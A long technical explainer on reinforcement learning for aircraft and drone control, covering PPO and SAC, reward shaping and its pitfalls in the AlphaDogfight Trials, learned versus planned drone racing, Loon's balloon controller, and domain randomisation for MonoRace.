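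The horizon in seconds also depends on how often the policy acts. PHANG-MAN used a discount factor of 0.99 throughout, which gives its three flying policies a horizon of 2 seconds. Its selector chooses ten times a second, so the same factor gives it a horizon of 10 seconds. *Deep Reinforcement Learning based Control Design for Aircraft Recovery from Loss-of-Control Scenario* (Sayyed, Konar and Sinha, 2026) trained a policy to bring a simulated F-18 out of a flat spin. It used 0.99 with steps of a hundredth of a second, giving a horizon of one second. That can be enough for this task, because the reward at every step depends on how fast the aircraft is rotating.

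### Two ways to update the policy

Proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, trained both MonoRace and the spin-recovery policy. The software flies a batch of simulated flights with the current policy, estimates the advantage of every command, and adjusts the actor to increase

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\min\left(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\right)\right]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the batch, and $\rho_t$ is the probability of the command under the adjusted policy divided by its probability under the policy that flew the batch. The clip function keeps this ratio between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$. With a typical $\epsilon$ of 0.2, raising a good command's probability from 10% to 12% increases $L$, but raising it further adds nothing. The limit is there because a batch flown by the old policy is a poor guide to a policy that behaves very differently.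 After a few adjustments, PPO discards the batch and collects a new one with the updated policy.

PHANG-MAN's training used soft actor-critic, or SAC, which looks for the policy that maximises

$$J = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[r_t + \alpha\, \mathcal{H}\left(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)\right)\right]$$

(leaving out the discount). $\mathcal{H}$ is the entropy of the policy $\pi$, which measures how widely the policy spreads probability across commands, and $\alpha$ sets how much entropy counts relative to reward. If breaking left and breaking right are equally good, SAC favours a policy that keeps both. Its critic estimates the value of each command in each state, and the actor shifts towards commands with high estimates.

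SAC can also learn from flights by earlier versions of the policy. PHANG-MAN's training kept the last 5 million steps, about 28 hours of simulated flight, and reused them. Reusing flights helps when the simulator is slow, as it was for Pope and colleagues, whose training speed depended mainly on how fast their processors could run the F-16 model. PPO needs more new flights, so it suits a fast simulator.

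### When the reward hardly ever comes

Neither method can learn much if the policy never earns a reward. In PHANG-MAN's tournament, an agent scored only by keeping its opponent inside a cone 2° wide ahead of its nose, at a distance of 500 to 3,000 feet. That cone covers about 1/13,000 of the directions in which the nose could point. An untrained policy that moves the stick at random will almost never score, and a long run of zero rewards doesn't show which commands were better.

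The usual remedy for such a sparse reward is reward shaping, which adds smaller rewards for progress towards the goal. The policy may then learn to collect these smaller rewards instead of reaching the goal. In *AlphaDogfight Trials*, DeMay, White and colleagues (2022) warn that shaping often encourages behaviour its designers did not intend, and that it can keep the policy from finding the best solution because the developer has already specified part of the answer.

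One kind of shaping avoids both problems, at least in theory. The engineer gives every state a potential $\Phi$, a number that rises as the aircraft gets closer to the goal, and adds to each step's reward

$$F_t = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

When the software adds up the extra rewards over a whole flight with the usual discounts, all the terms cancel except the potentials at the start and end. If every finished flight ends with a potential of zero, the total extra reward is the same for every path from a given start, so it can't change which policy is best and only makes good commands show up sooner. The first section's points for getting closer to B worked much the same way.

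Sayyed and colleagues added shaping of this kind to their spin-recovery reward, but most of that reward is ordinary penalties and bonuses. It penalises rotation, and once the rotation has dropped below about 10° a second on each axis, it also rewards holding the right attitude. Penalties like these can make crashing score better than flying on, because a crash stops them. In the spin where their flights begin, the aircraft loses about 3 points a step, so at a discount of 0.99 spinning forever would lose about 300 points. The penalty for failure is 1,000 points, so ending the flight early scores worse than continuing to spin.

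### Two turns towards a gate

Bahnam and colleagues combined several reward terms to train MonoRace for drone racing. They rewarded each metre of progress towards the next gate and subtracted 10 points for a crash. They subtracted smaller amounts when the gate was more than 60° from the camera's line of sight or when a motor command changed too abruptly.

Suppose a similar drone is flying at 20 metres per second and, to keep the numbers simple, chooses a command only ten times a second. It can turn hard or gently. The discount factor is 0.95, which gives a horizon of two seconds. The values below are invented.

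| | Hard turn | Gentle turn |
|---|---|---|
| Progress, 1 point per metre | 2.00 m: +2.00 | 1.90 m: +1.90 |
| Camera angle, −0.5 per radian if over 60° | 70°: −0.61 | 45°: 0 |
| Smoothness, −0.05 per unit of change above 0.3, for each of four motors | Change of 0.6: −0.06 | Change of 0.2: 0 |
| Crash, −10 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward for this step | 1.33 | 1.90 |
| Value of the next state × 0.95 | 36 × 0.95 = 34.20 | 35 × 0.95 = 33.25 |
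| Total | 35.53 | 35.15 |

The gentle turn gives more reward in this step, but the hard turn has the higher total. It leaves the drone better lined up for the gate after next, which makes the value of the next state one point higher. Training would therefore make the hard turn more likely.

Suppose the hard turn also adds a 1% chance of crashing. A crash incurs the 10-point penalty and loses the 36 points the drone would otherwise have earned. The expected loss is 1% of 46 points, or 0.44 after discounting by one step, which makes the gentle turn the better choice. Most of that loss is future reward, so a policy can learn to avoid crashes even when the penalty itself is small.

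Changing one term in the reward can change how the drone flies. For slower and safer versions of MonoRace, Bahnam and colleagues capped the progress that a single step could earn, so flying faster than the cap earned no extra reward. To stop the switching that had overheated an early policy's motors, the team tried two penalties, one on low motor commands and one on abrupt changes. The second worked better and became the standard.

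### The angle missing from PHANG-MAN's shooters

PHANG-MAN provides an even clearer case. Pope and colleagues built its rewards from two angles. The track angle is 0° when the agent's nose points straight at the opponent. The adverse angle gives the agent's position around the opponent, from 0° directly behind its tail to 180° directly in front of its nose. The reward for the control-zone policy uses both angles. The two shooter policies have a term for the track angle only. With the nose exactly on the opponent, these terms give:

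| Agent's position | Control-zone policy | Shooter policies |
|---|---|---|
| Directly behind the opponent | +1 | 0 (the maximum) |
| Head-on | −1 | 0 (the maximum) |

Until one of the aircraft is in a position to fire, the shooters' reward does not distinguish between facing an opponent head-on and being behind it. Pointing the nose at an opponent is usually quicker than flying round behind it. The shooters lose points for being in the opponent's sights, but only within about 2° of its nose. Both learned to attack from every side, including head-on.

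Other training settings can affect behaviour in the same way. Fights often ended moments after the first hit, leaving few examples of shooting to learn from, so Pope and colleagues gave both aircraft ten times their normal health when training the shooters. With that much health, there would nearly always have been another exchange. The team suspects the extra health is why PHANG-MAN broke off nearly won attacks in the tournament final to set up the next exchange.

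### The AlphaDogfight Trials

The tournament was the AlphaDogfight Trials, which DARPA set up to test whether software could learn close-range air combat. DeMay and colleagues at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) built the simulator and ran the event. Eight teams took part, including a university institute and Lockheed Martin. Their agents fought APL's agents in November 2019 and January 2020, and the finals were on 18–20 August 2020.

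Each fight matched two simulated F-16s armed only with guns. The guns did damage fastest at a range of 500 feet, and the rate fell to zero at 3,000 feet. An aircraft lost when its health ran out or it descended below 1,000 feet, but near misses carried no penalty. If neither aircraft had lost after five minutes, the fight was a draw.

Heron Systems' agent beat Lockheed Martin's PHANG-MAN by 16 to 4 in the final, mainly through accurate head-on gun attacks. PHANG-MAN scored 7% more shots, but from farther away, where they did less damage. Against other software, Heron's agent had 213 kills and 16 losses, according to the Center for Public Integrity.

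It then fought an F-16 pilot with the call sign Banger, a graduate of the Air Force's weapons instructor course who flew with a virtual-reality headset. The agent won all five fights, most of them with quick kills as the aircraft first met. Banger survived those early passes only in the last fight, by manoeuvring hard out of the plane of the fight. PHANG-MAN also beat a weapons instructor pilot 5–0, with shots from head-on and from the side.

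The Georgia Tech Research Institute (GTRI), which had its own team in the contest, called the head-on shot difficult to execute and not typical of fighter pilots. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial*, Banger points out that the agent was free of the training and habits of an Air Force pilot. Pilots seldom practise the head-on shot, partly because of rules on how close to pass and from what angle to fire. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Operations Rules and Procedures* (2022) normally requires aircraft to stay at least 500 feet apart in air-to-air training. It also tells attackers to stop any gun attack from more than 135° off the target's tail once they are within 9,000 feet. The whole scoring range of the trials lies inside that distance, so the rule would have barred every shot from within 45° of the opponent's nose. The angle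 in this rule is the adverse angle, which is missing from the shooters' position term.

These rules are meant to prevent collisions in peacetime training and do not show that a head-on shot is a bad tactic in war. But they make the 5–0 score hard to interpret, because Banger began with tactics shaped by the rules, against an agent that had never had to follow them. The agent also had exact data on both aircraft at every moment. Aviation Today (2020) reports that a commentator at the event, a weapons school graduate, described the agent's aim as "superhuman" but noted that no pilot gets such data in a real fight. The trials are good evidence that reinforcement learning can find effective tactics for the contest as scored, but much weaker evidence about combat between real aircraft.

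### Building the rules into training

An engineer can turn the 135° rule into a reward term, but the penalty must outweigh what the shot earns. If a shot earns 3 points and breaking the rule carries a 2-point penalty, training still favours the shot. A 4-point penalty favours holding fire, unless the shot also leads to a better position worth more than 1 point. The engineer could instead stop counting damage from barred shots, which removes the incentive without having to choose a penalty.

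It also helps if the penalty begins before the aircraft reaches the limit. A PHANG-MAN agent loses the fight if it flies below 1,000 feet, but its altitude penalty is already close to zero at 1,400 feet, 2 points per step at 1,300 and almost 4 at 1,200. The penalty makes a violation less likely but doesn't rule one out, and PHANG-MAN's agents still occasionally lost a fight by flying too low.

The trials led into DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme, which put learned agents in control of the X-62A, a modified F-16 with safety pilots aboard. The agents' simulations had no rules against overloading the airframe, so the developers added them before the live flights, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. In Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* (2024), the commandant of the Air Force's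 test pilot school says that trust, in this programme, means the agent achieves the aims of the dogfight while complying with the written norms that human pilots follow.

DARPA says in Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* that the agents broke none of the training rules in the 2023 test campaign against a piloted F-16. The reward alone doesn't explain this, since Breaking Defense (2024) describes engineers encoding safety algorithms for the AI pilot, sometimes changing the flight software within a day, with failsafes also in place. Officials have withheld the results of the dogfights, so outsiders can't tell how much fighting ability the agents lost by following the rules.

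### Choosing the opponents

What a policy learns also depends on the situations it trains in. A curriculum starts with easy situations and makes them harder as the policy improves. DeMay and colleagues used curricula for APL's own learned agents, moving a step closer to the full fight each time an agent reached a set win rate. They argue that a well-designed curriculum can make reward shaping unnecessary. The designer must instead create a series of tasks that leads to the real one.

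An agent training for dogfights soon has nothing more to learn from a fixed opponent. Self-play solves this by training the agent against copies of itself. APL's system kept a library of frozen earlier versions. When the newest version won often enough against them, the system added a copy of it to the library and continued training. It rated the versions with Elo, the rating system used in chess, and chose stronger opponents more often. It still used weaker ones so that the agent didn't specialise in beating a single style.

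Pope and colleagues combined the two approaches. PHANG-MAN first fought simple scripted opponents. Once it was winning more often than losing, the researchers added tougher ones, including its own earlier versions and imitations of rival teams' agents, for a total of thirty besides itself. The software then used recent results to favour opponents that were hard for PHANG-MAN to beat. Each opponent appeared in between 0.2% and 11.7% of fights.

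The weakness of self-play is that a policy learns to beat the particular opponents it meets. Pope and colleagues found that each flying policy's performance depended on the opponent and the starting positions, and that none was best everywhere. An agent with an excellent record against its whole library of training opponents can still lose to an opponent whose style is missing from the library, and human pilots might well have such a style.

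### What training costs

Each of PHANG-MAN's flying policies took up to a month to reach its best performance, and the selector took up to a week. They trained on a rented machine that had 64 processors and 8 graphics cards and ran 21 simulations at once. The spin-recovery policy needed much less training. It used 6,000 simulated flights of at most 200 seconds each, for a total of at most two weeks of flying.

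When each training run takes a month, a team can test only a few versions of a reward before a deadline, so a badly chosen term can easily remain in the reward until the aircraft faces a real opponent. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that training for the Air Combat Evolution programme can take years, and that teams often skip trying other algorithms to stay on schedule. By contrast, another team took a new type of network from training to live flight in six months.

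Some designers leave out the extra stages. Greco (2026), in a thesis on simulated F-16 dogfights, uses self-play against frozen opponents with no curriculum or examples from human pilots, so the tactics have to come from the reward alone.

### Learning from pilots instead

Imitation learning takes its behaviour from an expert. Engineers record a pilot's flights as pairs of observations $o_i$ and commands $a_i$, then adjust the network to reduce the average difference between its commands and the pilot's:

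$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left\lVert \pi(o_i) - a_i \right\rVert^2$$

This simplest version, behavioural cloning, needs no reward and no random exploration. It can also pick up habits that nobody wrote down. *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (2024) lists attacking from the direction of the sun among the principles of dogfighting. This tactic gave no advantage to an agent trained by reward in the AlphaDogfight simulator, because both sides always had exact data on each other's position. A network that copied real pilots might learn it if its observations included the sun's direction. It would probably also hold fire when head-on, since the pilots in the recordings were following the training rules.

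A cloned policy's errors can build on each other. If the policy gets one command in a thousand badly wrong and issues 50 commands a second, it will make such an error every 20 seconds on average. The error puts the aircraft in a situation that a skilled pilot would rarely get into, so the recordings contain few examples of how to recover. The next command is then more likely to be wrong too. Engineers can reduce the problem by having experts demonstrate recoveries or say what they would have done in the situations the policy reached.

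Gaps in the recordings also limit the tactics a policy can learn from them. If no recorded pilot fires head-on, the recordings contain no examples of how to defend against an opponent who does. Cloning also doesn't test whether another command would have worked better, so the policy is unlikely to outperform a good pilot. Engineers often use imitation to get a policy flying and then improve it with reinforcement learning. This second stage trains the policy to maximize reward, so the pilot's habits can disappear unless the training objective includes a term to preserve them.

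The Air Combat Evolution programme relied on billions of simulations instead of pilots' engagement reports, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Pilots can still influence an agent that doesn't learn by copying them. Fighter pilots helped Pope and colleagues design the reward for the control-zone policy. A former pilot and an Air Force officer then watched recordings of PHANG-MAN's fights, and the team kept adjusting the rewards based on what the two saw.

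## Following a planned path compared with pursuing the goal directly

Engineers can also race a drone without any learning, by computing the fastest route through the gates in advance and using a conventional controller to keep the drone on it. *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (Song, Romero and colleagues, 2023) compared this approach with a policy trained with no route, only a reward for getting through the gates. At racing speed the policy was far more reliable, and the team ran two further experiments to find out why.

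### Model predictive control

The conventional methods in the study both use model predictive control (MPC), which does its searching during the flight. A mathematical model of the drone, $f$, predicts the next state from the current state and command, and the controller looks for the commands that minimise a total cost over the next $N$ steps:

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \; \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} c(x_k, u_k) + c_N(x_N) \quad \text{where} \quad x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k)$$

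The controller then carries out only the first command, measures the drone's new state and solves the whole problem again. The search has to finish before the next command is due, so $N$, the number of steps planned ahead, is usually small and the cost function has to be simple and smooth. Lap time is a poor cost function because the lap ends long after the last planned step. Engineers therefore use an easier objective that should lead to a fast lap.

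In trajectory tracking, the controller follows a plan that specifies the drone's full state at every moment. It minimises the squared difference between the predicted and planned states and commands. Computing the fastest such plan takes hours, so engineers do it before the flight. Contouring control uses only the plan's path, not its timing. Its objective rewards progress along the path and penalises straying from it.

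Suppose a drone flying at 20 metres per second is exactly on the path but a tenth of a second late. Trajectory tracking counts this as an error of 2 metres, while contouring control counts no error because the drone is on the path. The fastest plan already uses all the available thrust, so a drone using trajectory tracking can't speed up to catch up, but it can reduce the error by cutting the next corner, where the gate is.

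Song and colleagues gave the learned policy a different objective, called gate progress. Its reward at each step is

$$r_k = \lVert g - p_{k-1} \rVert - \lVert g - p_k \rVert - 0.01\,\lVert \omega_k \rVert$$

where $g$ is the centre of the next gate, $p_k$ is the drone's position and $\omega_k$ is its rotation rate. The policy also loses 10 points for a collision and gains 10 for finishing. Any path through the gates is allowed.

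### One track and three versions of the drone

All three methods used the same simple, nominal model of the drone, either to train the policy or to plan and control the flight. The team tested them on that model, on a more realistic simulation of the propellers' aerodynamics, and on a real drone. The simulated tests started from 50 random positions and included a delay of 40 milliseconds. In the nominal tests, the team also varied drag and thrust to imitate effects the model leaves out. The table shows each method's success rate and average lap time.

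| | Trajectory tracking | Contouring control | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal model | 44%, 4.92 s | 76%, 5.03 s | 100%, 5.14 s |
| Realistic model | 0% | 20%, 5.34 s | 100%, 5.26 s |
| Real drone | 0% | 50%, 5.54 s | 85%, 5.35 s |

The learned policy was the slowest of the three methods with the nominal model, but it had the advantage when the model was wrong. With trajectory tracking, the real drone crashed immediately after launch because it left the planned trajectory while its motors were already at full thrust.

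### Is it the method or the objective?

The policy differs from the other two controllers in how engineers optimise it and in what they optimise it for. Song and colleagues separated the effects of these two differences.

They first trained a new policy to track the planned trajectory, using the same objective function as the MPC controller. The policy's average tracking error was higher than the MPC controller's with both the nominal and the realistic model, which suggests that reinforcement learning is not simply the better optimiser. The policy still flew the nominal lap in the optimal 4.9 seconds, but both controllers failed with the realistic model.

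The second test compared two policies trained with the same learning algorithm, one rewarded for tracking the trajectory and the other for gate progress. Neither policy was trained on varied versions of the drone, so such training can't explain any difference between them. The tracking policy failed with the realistic model. The gate-progress policy passed every gate and kept the drone farther from the gates' edges.

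Song and colleagues conclude that the gate-progress policy's advantage comes from its objective. Their plots of the value function in front of one gate suggest how. For the tracking policy, a position's value depends on how close it is to the planned state, even if the drone can no longer reach that state. For the gate-progress policy, values are low near the gate's frame and high near a good path through the gate. A drone that drifts off course under this policy can therefore take the best path from its new position instead of returning to a planned trajectory.

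The team also built a more powerful drone, with a maximum thrust 12 times its weight, and let a gate-progress policy use all of that thrust. The drone completed all 15 of its test laps and reached 108 kilometres per hour. On another track, a policy trained for ten minutes beat three professional pilots who had practised for a week in time trials. The policy had much better information than the pilots, because 36 motion-capture cameras around the arena measured the drone's position almost perfectly.

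### How far the result reaches

The success rates make planning look worse than it is, because the planned trajectory left no margin for error. In earlier work on the same track, a drone following a plan that used less than its full thrust succeeded every time, with a lap of 6.12 seconds. Contouring control, tuned by an expert for reliability, took 5.8 seconds. These laps are 14% and 8% slower than the policy's 5.35 seconds, but tracking the lower-thrust plan was more reliable than the policy, which failed on 15% of its real flights. The lower-thrust plan could easily be the better choice for an aircraft that doesn't have to race.

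Gate progress is also a proxy for the real goal, lap time. Song and colleagues use it because lap time is available too rarely to learn from. The experiments therefore compare two proxies for lap time, and the better one happens not to specify a path.

The two tests also did not try MPC with the gate-progress objective. Song and colleagues considered this impossible for classical methods because the objective is nonlinear and nonconvex, so a search can get stuck on a solution that is only better than its close neighbours. In *Rethinking Reference Trajectories in Agile Drone Racing*, Zhao, Guan and Li (2025) avoid this problem with a controller that simulates thousands of random variations on its last command sequence over a short horizon (0.6 seconds in their simulations) and averages them, giving much more weight to the best. This method works with almost any objective. On three simulated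 tracks, the controller took 2 to 4% longer than the theoretical optimum, and on a small real track it took 6.56 seconds against an optimum of 6.33.

A controller can therefore pursue the gates directly without learning, which fits the claim that the objective and the method are separate. But the fastest real flight in this study, at 5.84 seconds, used ordinary contouring control. It beat the "optimum", probably because it passed farther from the gate centres. Zhao and colleagues also had to add a penalty for straying near a gate. They measured speed and accuracy but not how often the drone finishes when its model is wrong, so the robustness that Song and colleagues found remains untested for direct pursuit without learning.

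Planning also has an advantage when the course changes. Zhao and colleagues point out that a policy trained for one track may not work on another, while their controller only needs the new gate positions. However, *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* (2025) argues that MPC needs an accurate model of the drone, which is hard to obtain for violent manoeuvres, and that learning removes this requirement. Learning removes it only in part, since Song and colleagues carefully measured their real drone before training and simulated its delay.

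In an actual race, a drone with a learned policy beat one that followed a planned path, but other large differences between the drones may have affected the result. *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (Azhari, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes the drone that took third place in the main time trial at the Abu Dhabi competition. It used MPC to follow a trajectory planned before the race, and its top speed was 43 kilometres per hour. MonoRace won the competition with a learned policy and reached 100 kilometres per hour. But MonoRace's software also processed three times as many camera images per second, and a drone with a poor estimate of its position has to fly slowly whatever its controller. Azhari and colleagues chose planning because they thought a learned policy would be hard to get working in the short time they had to prepare.

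### A balloon that can only go up or down

Loon, a sister company of Google, used balloons in the stratosphere to provide internet access. The balloons had no engines, so they steered by pumping air in or letting it out to change height, then drifting on the wind there. The task was to stay within 50 kilometres of a ground station, and the score was the share of time spent within that range.

Loon's engineers had spent years refining a hand-built controller called StationSeeker. *Drifting Efficiently Through the Stratosphere Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Candido, 2020) describes its replacement, a neural network trained on tens of millions of hours of simulated flight. The network estimates the range of returns that could follow from each available action, and a separate safety layer limits what the network can do. According to the team's paper in *Nature*, quoted by AI Business, StationSeeker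 spent an average of 40.5% of the time inside the circle and the learned controller 55.1%, a difference of about 3.5 hours a day.

The team also tested the two controllers in flight. In July 2019, two balloons flew near each other over Peru, and the one with the learned controller stayed closer to its target throughout. A 39-day test at a Pacific location where StationSeeker was known to do very well included nearly 3,000 flight hours under the learned controller. Candido reports that the learned controller kept its balloons in range more often and used less power, but gives no percentages for these flights.

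StationSeeker followed hand-written rules, not a planned path, so this comparison is between learned and hand-written control. The balloons' behaviour still resembles that of the drones. *The Balloon Learning Environment* (Greaves and Castro, 2022) describes a case in which StationSeeker heads straight for the centre of the circle and the wind then carries it out the other side. The learned controller stays near the edge and remains inside for longer, because it does not use closeness to the centre as a proxy for staying in the circle.

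In the *Nature* commentary *Autonomous balloons take flight with AI*, Osprey notes that a balloon can hold its station only where winds at different heights blow in different directions. Near the equator, such conditions last for months at a time. Disturbances from higher latitudes probably made the task easier during the flights, and Osprey thinks the system might do less well elsewhere.

### A planner beats the learned balloon controller

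For five years after the Loon result, nobody compared its learned controller with a good planner. *High-Altitude Balloon Station-Keeping with First Order Model Predictive Control* (Pasetsky, Lin and colleagues, 2025) made that comparison in a public simulator. Every 72 minutes, its MPC controller makes a new 12-hour plan by starting from about a hundred rough plans and improving the best of them. Over 10,000 simulated two-day flights, it kept the balloon inside the circle 39.4% of the time, compared with 31.8% for Loon's learned controller, a difference of 1.8 hours a day.

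This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that learned controllers do better because they have a better objective. The planner minimised the squared distance to the station, plus a penalty for a low battery, which is much like the stand-in objective that limited StationSeeker. The learned controller's reward was mainly for time inside the circle. Yet the planner scored higher even on that reward, with the same information about the wind, so in this case it was better at optimising. Pasetsky and colleagues suggest that either the network couldn't represent a good long-range strategy or its training stopped too soon, but we can't tell which from their experiments. The learned controller may also have done worse because Loon trained it in a different, private simulator.

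The planner's lead over the learned controller disappeared when the team raised the wind forecast errors to about three times their normal size, and with larger errors the learned controller was ahead. The planner treats its wind estimate as exact, so a large error makes the whole plan unreliable. The racing results have a similar pattern. Trajectory tracking flew the fastest laps with the nominal model, but fewer than half of its flights succeeded, and none succeeded with the realistic model.

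The two vehicles also differ in the time available to compute each command. The planner needs 0.13 seconds of computation per control step, over a hundred times as much as the network. That doesn't matter for a balloon that acts every three minutes, but Song's policy issued a command every hundredth of a second. The case for a learned policy is therefore strongest where decisions must be fast and the model is poor. A planner may suit a slow aircraft with a decent model better, although most of the evidence for this comes from one simulator.

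### What engineers lose without a plan

A planned trajectory lists positions, speeds and attitudes, each with a time. Before takeoff, engineers can draw it on a map, measure its distance from every obstacle and confirm that it stays within the aircraft's limits. Azhari and colleagues modified their planner to keep the gates in the camera's view, and a team with such a plan can check the view at every point of the lap beforehand.

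The plan is also useful during the flight, because software can track the distance between the planned and actual positions and raise an alarm when it grows too large. Afterwards, engineers can compare the flown path with the planned one. If the drone hit a gate while following the plan closely, the plan was wrong, but if it was a metre off the plan, the fault lies in the control or the position estimate. Azhari and colleagues reconstructed their drone's flown paths from recorded images for this kind of analysis.

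Engineers can simulate a goal-directed policy to see what path the aircraft takes, but a slightly different starting position or set of conditions gives a different path, and no path is the correct one. An observer who sees the aircraft turn unexpectedly has no planned path to compare the turn with, so an unfamiliar manoeuvre is hard to tell from a fault. Engineers can partly make up for this by plotting which positions the value function rates as dangerous, as Song and colleagues did, but the plot doesn't show where the aircraft will go.

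Checking a plan is useful only if the aircraft can follow it. The real drone crashed at launch on a planned trajectory that passed through all the gates and could be inspected in every detail. Engineers can usually ensure that the aircraft can follow the plan by planning a slower flight.

### Keeping an optimiser inside a learned system

Several teams have tried to combine the two approaches. In *Actor-Critic Model Predictive Control*, Romero, Aljalbout and colleagues (2023) made an MPC optimiser the last layer of a learned policy. The neural network takes an observation and outputs a cost function. The optimiser then uses a model of the drone to find the commands that minimise this cost over a short horizon. During training, the software calculates how a small change in the cost function would change the optimiser's commands, and uses the result to adjust the network. The critic accounts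 for outcomes beyond the optimiser's horizon.

This hybrid raced as well as an ordinary learned policy, at up to 21 metres per second on a real drone. It also coped better when the team changed the drone's mass, its resistance to rotation or its maximum rotation rate, which Romero and colleagues attribute to the built-in model. Each solution contains a predicted path for the next moments of flight, so engineers can see where the drone is about to go, but not why the network chose the cost function that produced that path.

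In *Safe Learning-Based Adaptive Augmentation Control for Fixed-Wing UAV under Uncertainty*, Raguse, Kracke and colleagues (2026) give learning a much smaller role. They argue that learning a controller from scratch is unnecessary if engineers already have a model good enough to design a stabilising one. In their design, which they tested in simulation, a conventional controller flies the aircraft and a learned policy adds corrections for the model's errors. A filter then changes any command that would break a set limit.

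When the filter changes a command, the aircraft no longer does what the conventional controller commanded. The learned policy would treat the difference as another model error and counteract the filter. Raguse and colleagues therefore also apply the filter's change to the reference that the policy compares the aircraft with, so that the reference moves by the same amount as the aircraft and the change leaves the policy nothing to correct.

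Pasetsky and colleagues propose training Loon's network to copy their planner's decisions. If the copy performed as well as the planner, the original network must have been undertrained. The balloon would then have a controller nearly as good as the planner that used a fraction of the computation, but it would no longer produce a 12-hour plan that people could inspect.

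## From the simulator to the aircraft

An untrained policy moves the controls at random, which would wreck a real aircraft within seconds. Training also takes more flying than any aircraft could do. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) reports billions of simulated missions for one fighter project. One jet would need about 1,900 years to fly a billion one-minute missions. Engineers therefore train the policy in a simulator, freeze it, and load it onto an aircraft that the simulator models only approximately.

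### What differs in the air

A simulator's aerodynamics come from measurements, which can be rough. For *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning*, van Hamersveld, Smeur and Kriachko (2026) at Delft made three flights to measure how a 2.9 kg fixed-wing drone responds to its controls. They needed to know, among other things, how steeply lift rises with the angle at which the wing meets the air. The first flight gave a value of 1.3. The other two, the only ones with a wind vane to measure that angle, gave 3.1 and 2.9. Those two flights gave similar results for most values, but opposite directions for the small sideways force that the rudder produces.

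Control surfaces and engines also take time to respond. In the Delft simulator, the time constant is 0.05 seconds for the surfaces and 0.4 seconds for the throttle, so thrust takes 0.4 seconds to complete 63% of a commanded change. A policy trained in a simulator without this lag would learn to rely on bursts of thrust that the real motor delivers too late.

Sensor readings contain errors and arrive late. In their simulator, Marquis and Farhood add random errors to every sensor, with a standard deviation of 2 metres per second for airspeed and 3 centimetres for horizontal position. They also simulate turbulence, a steady wind of 3 to 5 metres per second, and a delay of up to one control step, or 0.04 seconds.

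The aircraft changes during a flight. A draining battery lowers a drone's top motor speed, as it did on SkyDreamer's flight with a failing battery. A jet gets lighter as it burns fuel.

### Domain randomisation

Engineers can't measure all of this precisely, so they train the policy on many slightly different versions of the aircraft, a method called domain randomisation. Before each simulated flight, the software draws new values for the simulator's physical parameters, each from a range around the best estimate.

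MonoRace's motors have an estimated time constant of 25 milliseconds. For a network called M17, Bahnam and colleagues varied this value by up to 50% in either direction, so one simulated drone might have a time constant of 13 milliseconds and the next 37. The table shows how much of a commanded speed change the motor completes in each case.

| Time constant | After 2 ms (one control step) | After 10 ms |
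|---|---|---|
| 12.5 ms | 15% | 55% |
| 25 ms | 8% | 33% |
| 37.5 ms | 5% | 23% |

The policy doesn't receive the drawn value. Training adjusts it to maximise the average return over all the simulated drones,

$$J = \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p(\xi)}\left[G(\xi)\right]$$

where $\xi$ is the full set of drawn parameters, $p(\xi)$ is the distribution they come from, and $G(\xi)$ is the return on a drone with those parameters. A manoeuvre that is very fast at 25 milliseconds but hits a gate at 37 lowers this average. The policy therefore learns manoeuvres that work acceptably over most of the range. It also learns to respond to differences that show up in its observation, such as a motor that is slow to speed up.

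The real aircraft won't match any of the simulated ones exactly. James Wang, a flight test engineer on one fighter project, told Aerospace America that the hope is that the real dynamics will fall among the variations in training.

This robustness usually reduces performance, because a policy that has to fly every drone in the range can't make full use of any one of them. The Delft team raised its randomisation from zero to 30% during training, a figure it took from earlier work. Van Hamersveld and colleagues say that this much randomisation degrades performance and may be unnecessary. MonoRace's fastest network, M16, trained with the thrust coefficient varying by only 15%, while its most reliable, M23, trained with 50%. But the two networks also had different rewards, so we can't attribute the difference in speed to randomisation alone.

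Randomisation also covers only the effects that someone has put into the simulator, and MonoRace's crashes mostly had other causes.

### MonoRace in Abu Dhabi

The Abu Dhabi competition took place on 11 and 12 April 2025, in a hall 100 metres long and 30 metres wide, with gate openings 1.5 metres across. MonoRace won the time trial, the drag race and the knockout tournament against human pilots. It came third in a race between four autonomous drones because it can't detect other aircraft and flew into one it was lapping.

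In the knockout tournament, MonoRace beat three human world champions. It finished its first two heats in 17.18 and 16.59 seconds. The official results list no finishing time for its human opponents in any of its three heats, and none for MonoRace in the final. Two of those pilots finished other heats, with best times of 19.71 and 20.74 seconds. The drone was clearly faster, but the outcome also depended on who finished.

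Bahnam and colleagues raced or tested six networks, each named after its fastest real time in whole seconds, from M16 to M23. They also flew each network 100 times in simulation, with every parameter varying by 30%. The average simulated times closely matched the real ones. On the fastest real lap, the measured forces and motor speeds sometimes went outside the 30% range, but the drone still finished.

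Simulated crash rates predicted real ones less accurately. All six networks finished about 90% of their simulated flights. In real flights, M23 finished 88.4% of 43, but M17 finished only five of seven. The simulator gives the policy a perfect position estimate, so it can't predict crashes caused by errors in that estimate.

Both of M17's crashes began with an overloaded accelerometer. M17 had finished two of four flights before the team added its model-based correction for bad readings, and it finished all three of its remaining flights afterward. Three flights are weak evidence, since a drone that finishes half its flights would finish three in a row one time in eight. The crash recordings are better evidence, because when the team reprocessed one with the correction, the estimated path led into the gate, as the real one had.

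Another fault came from a camera cable that bent under high thrust and touched other electronics. In ten recorded flights, between 8% and 75% of the images had faults, and the drone crashed in two of them. In one of these two flights, it flew more than 25 metres without a usable image and got through one gate before hitting the next. In another flight, it completed both laps although half of its images had faults.

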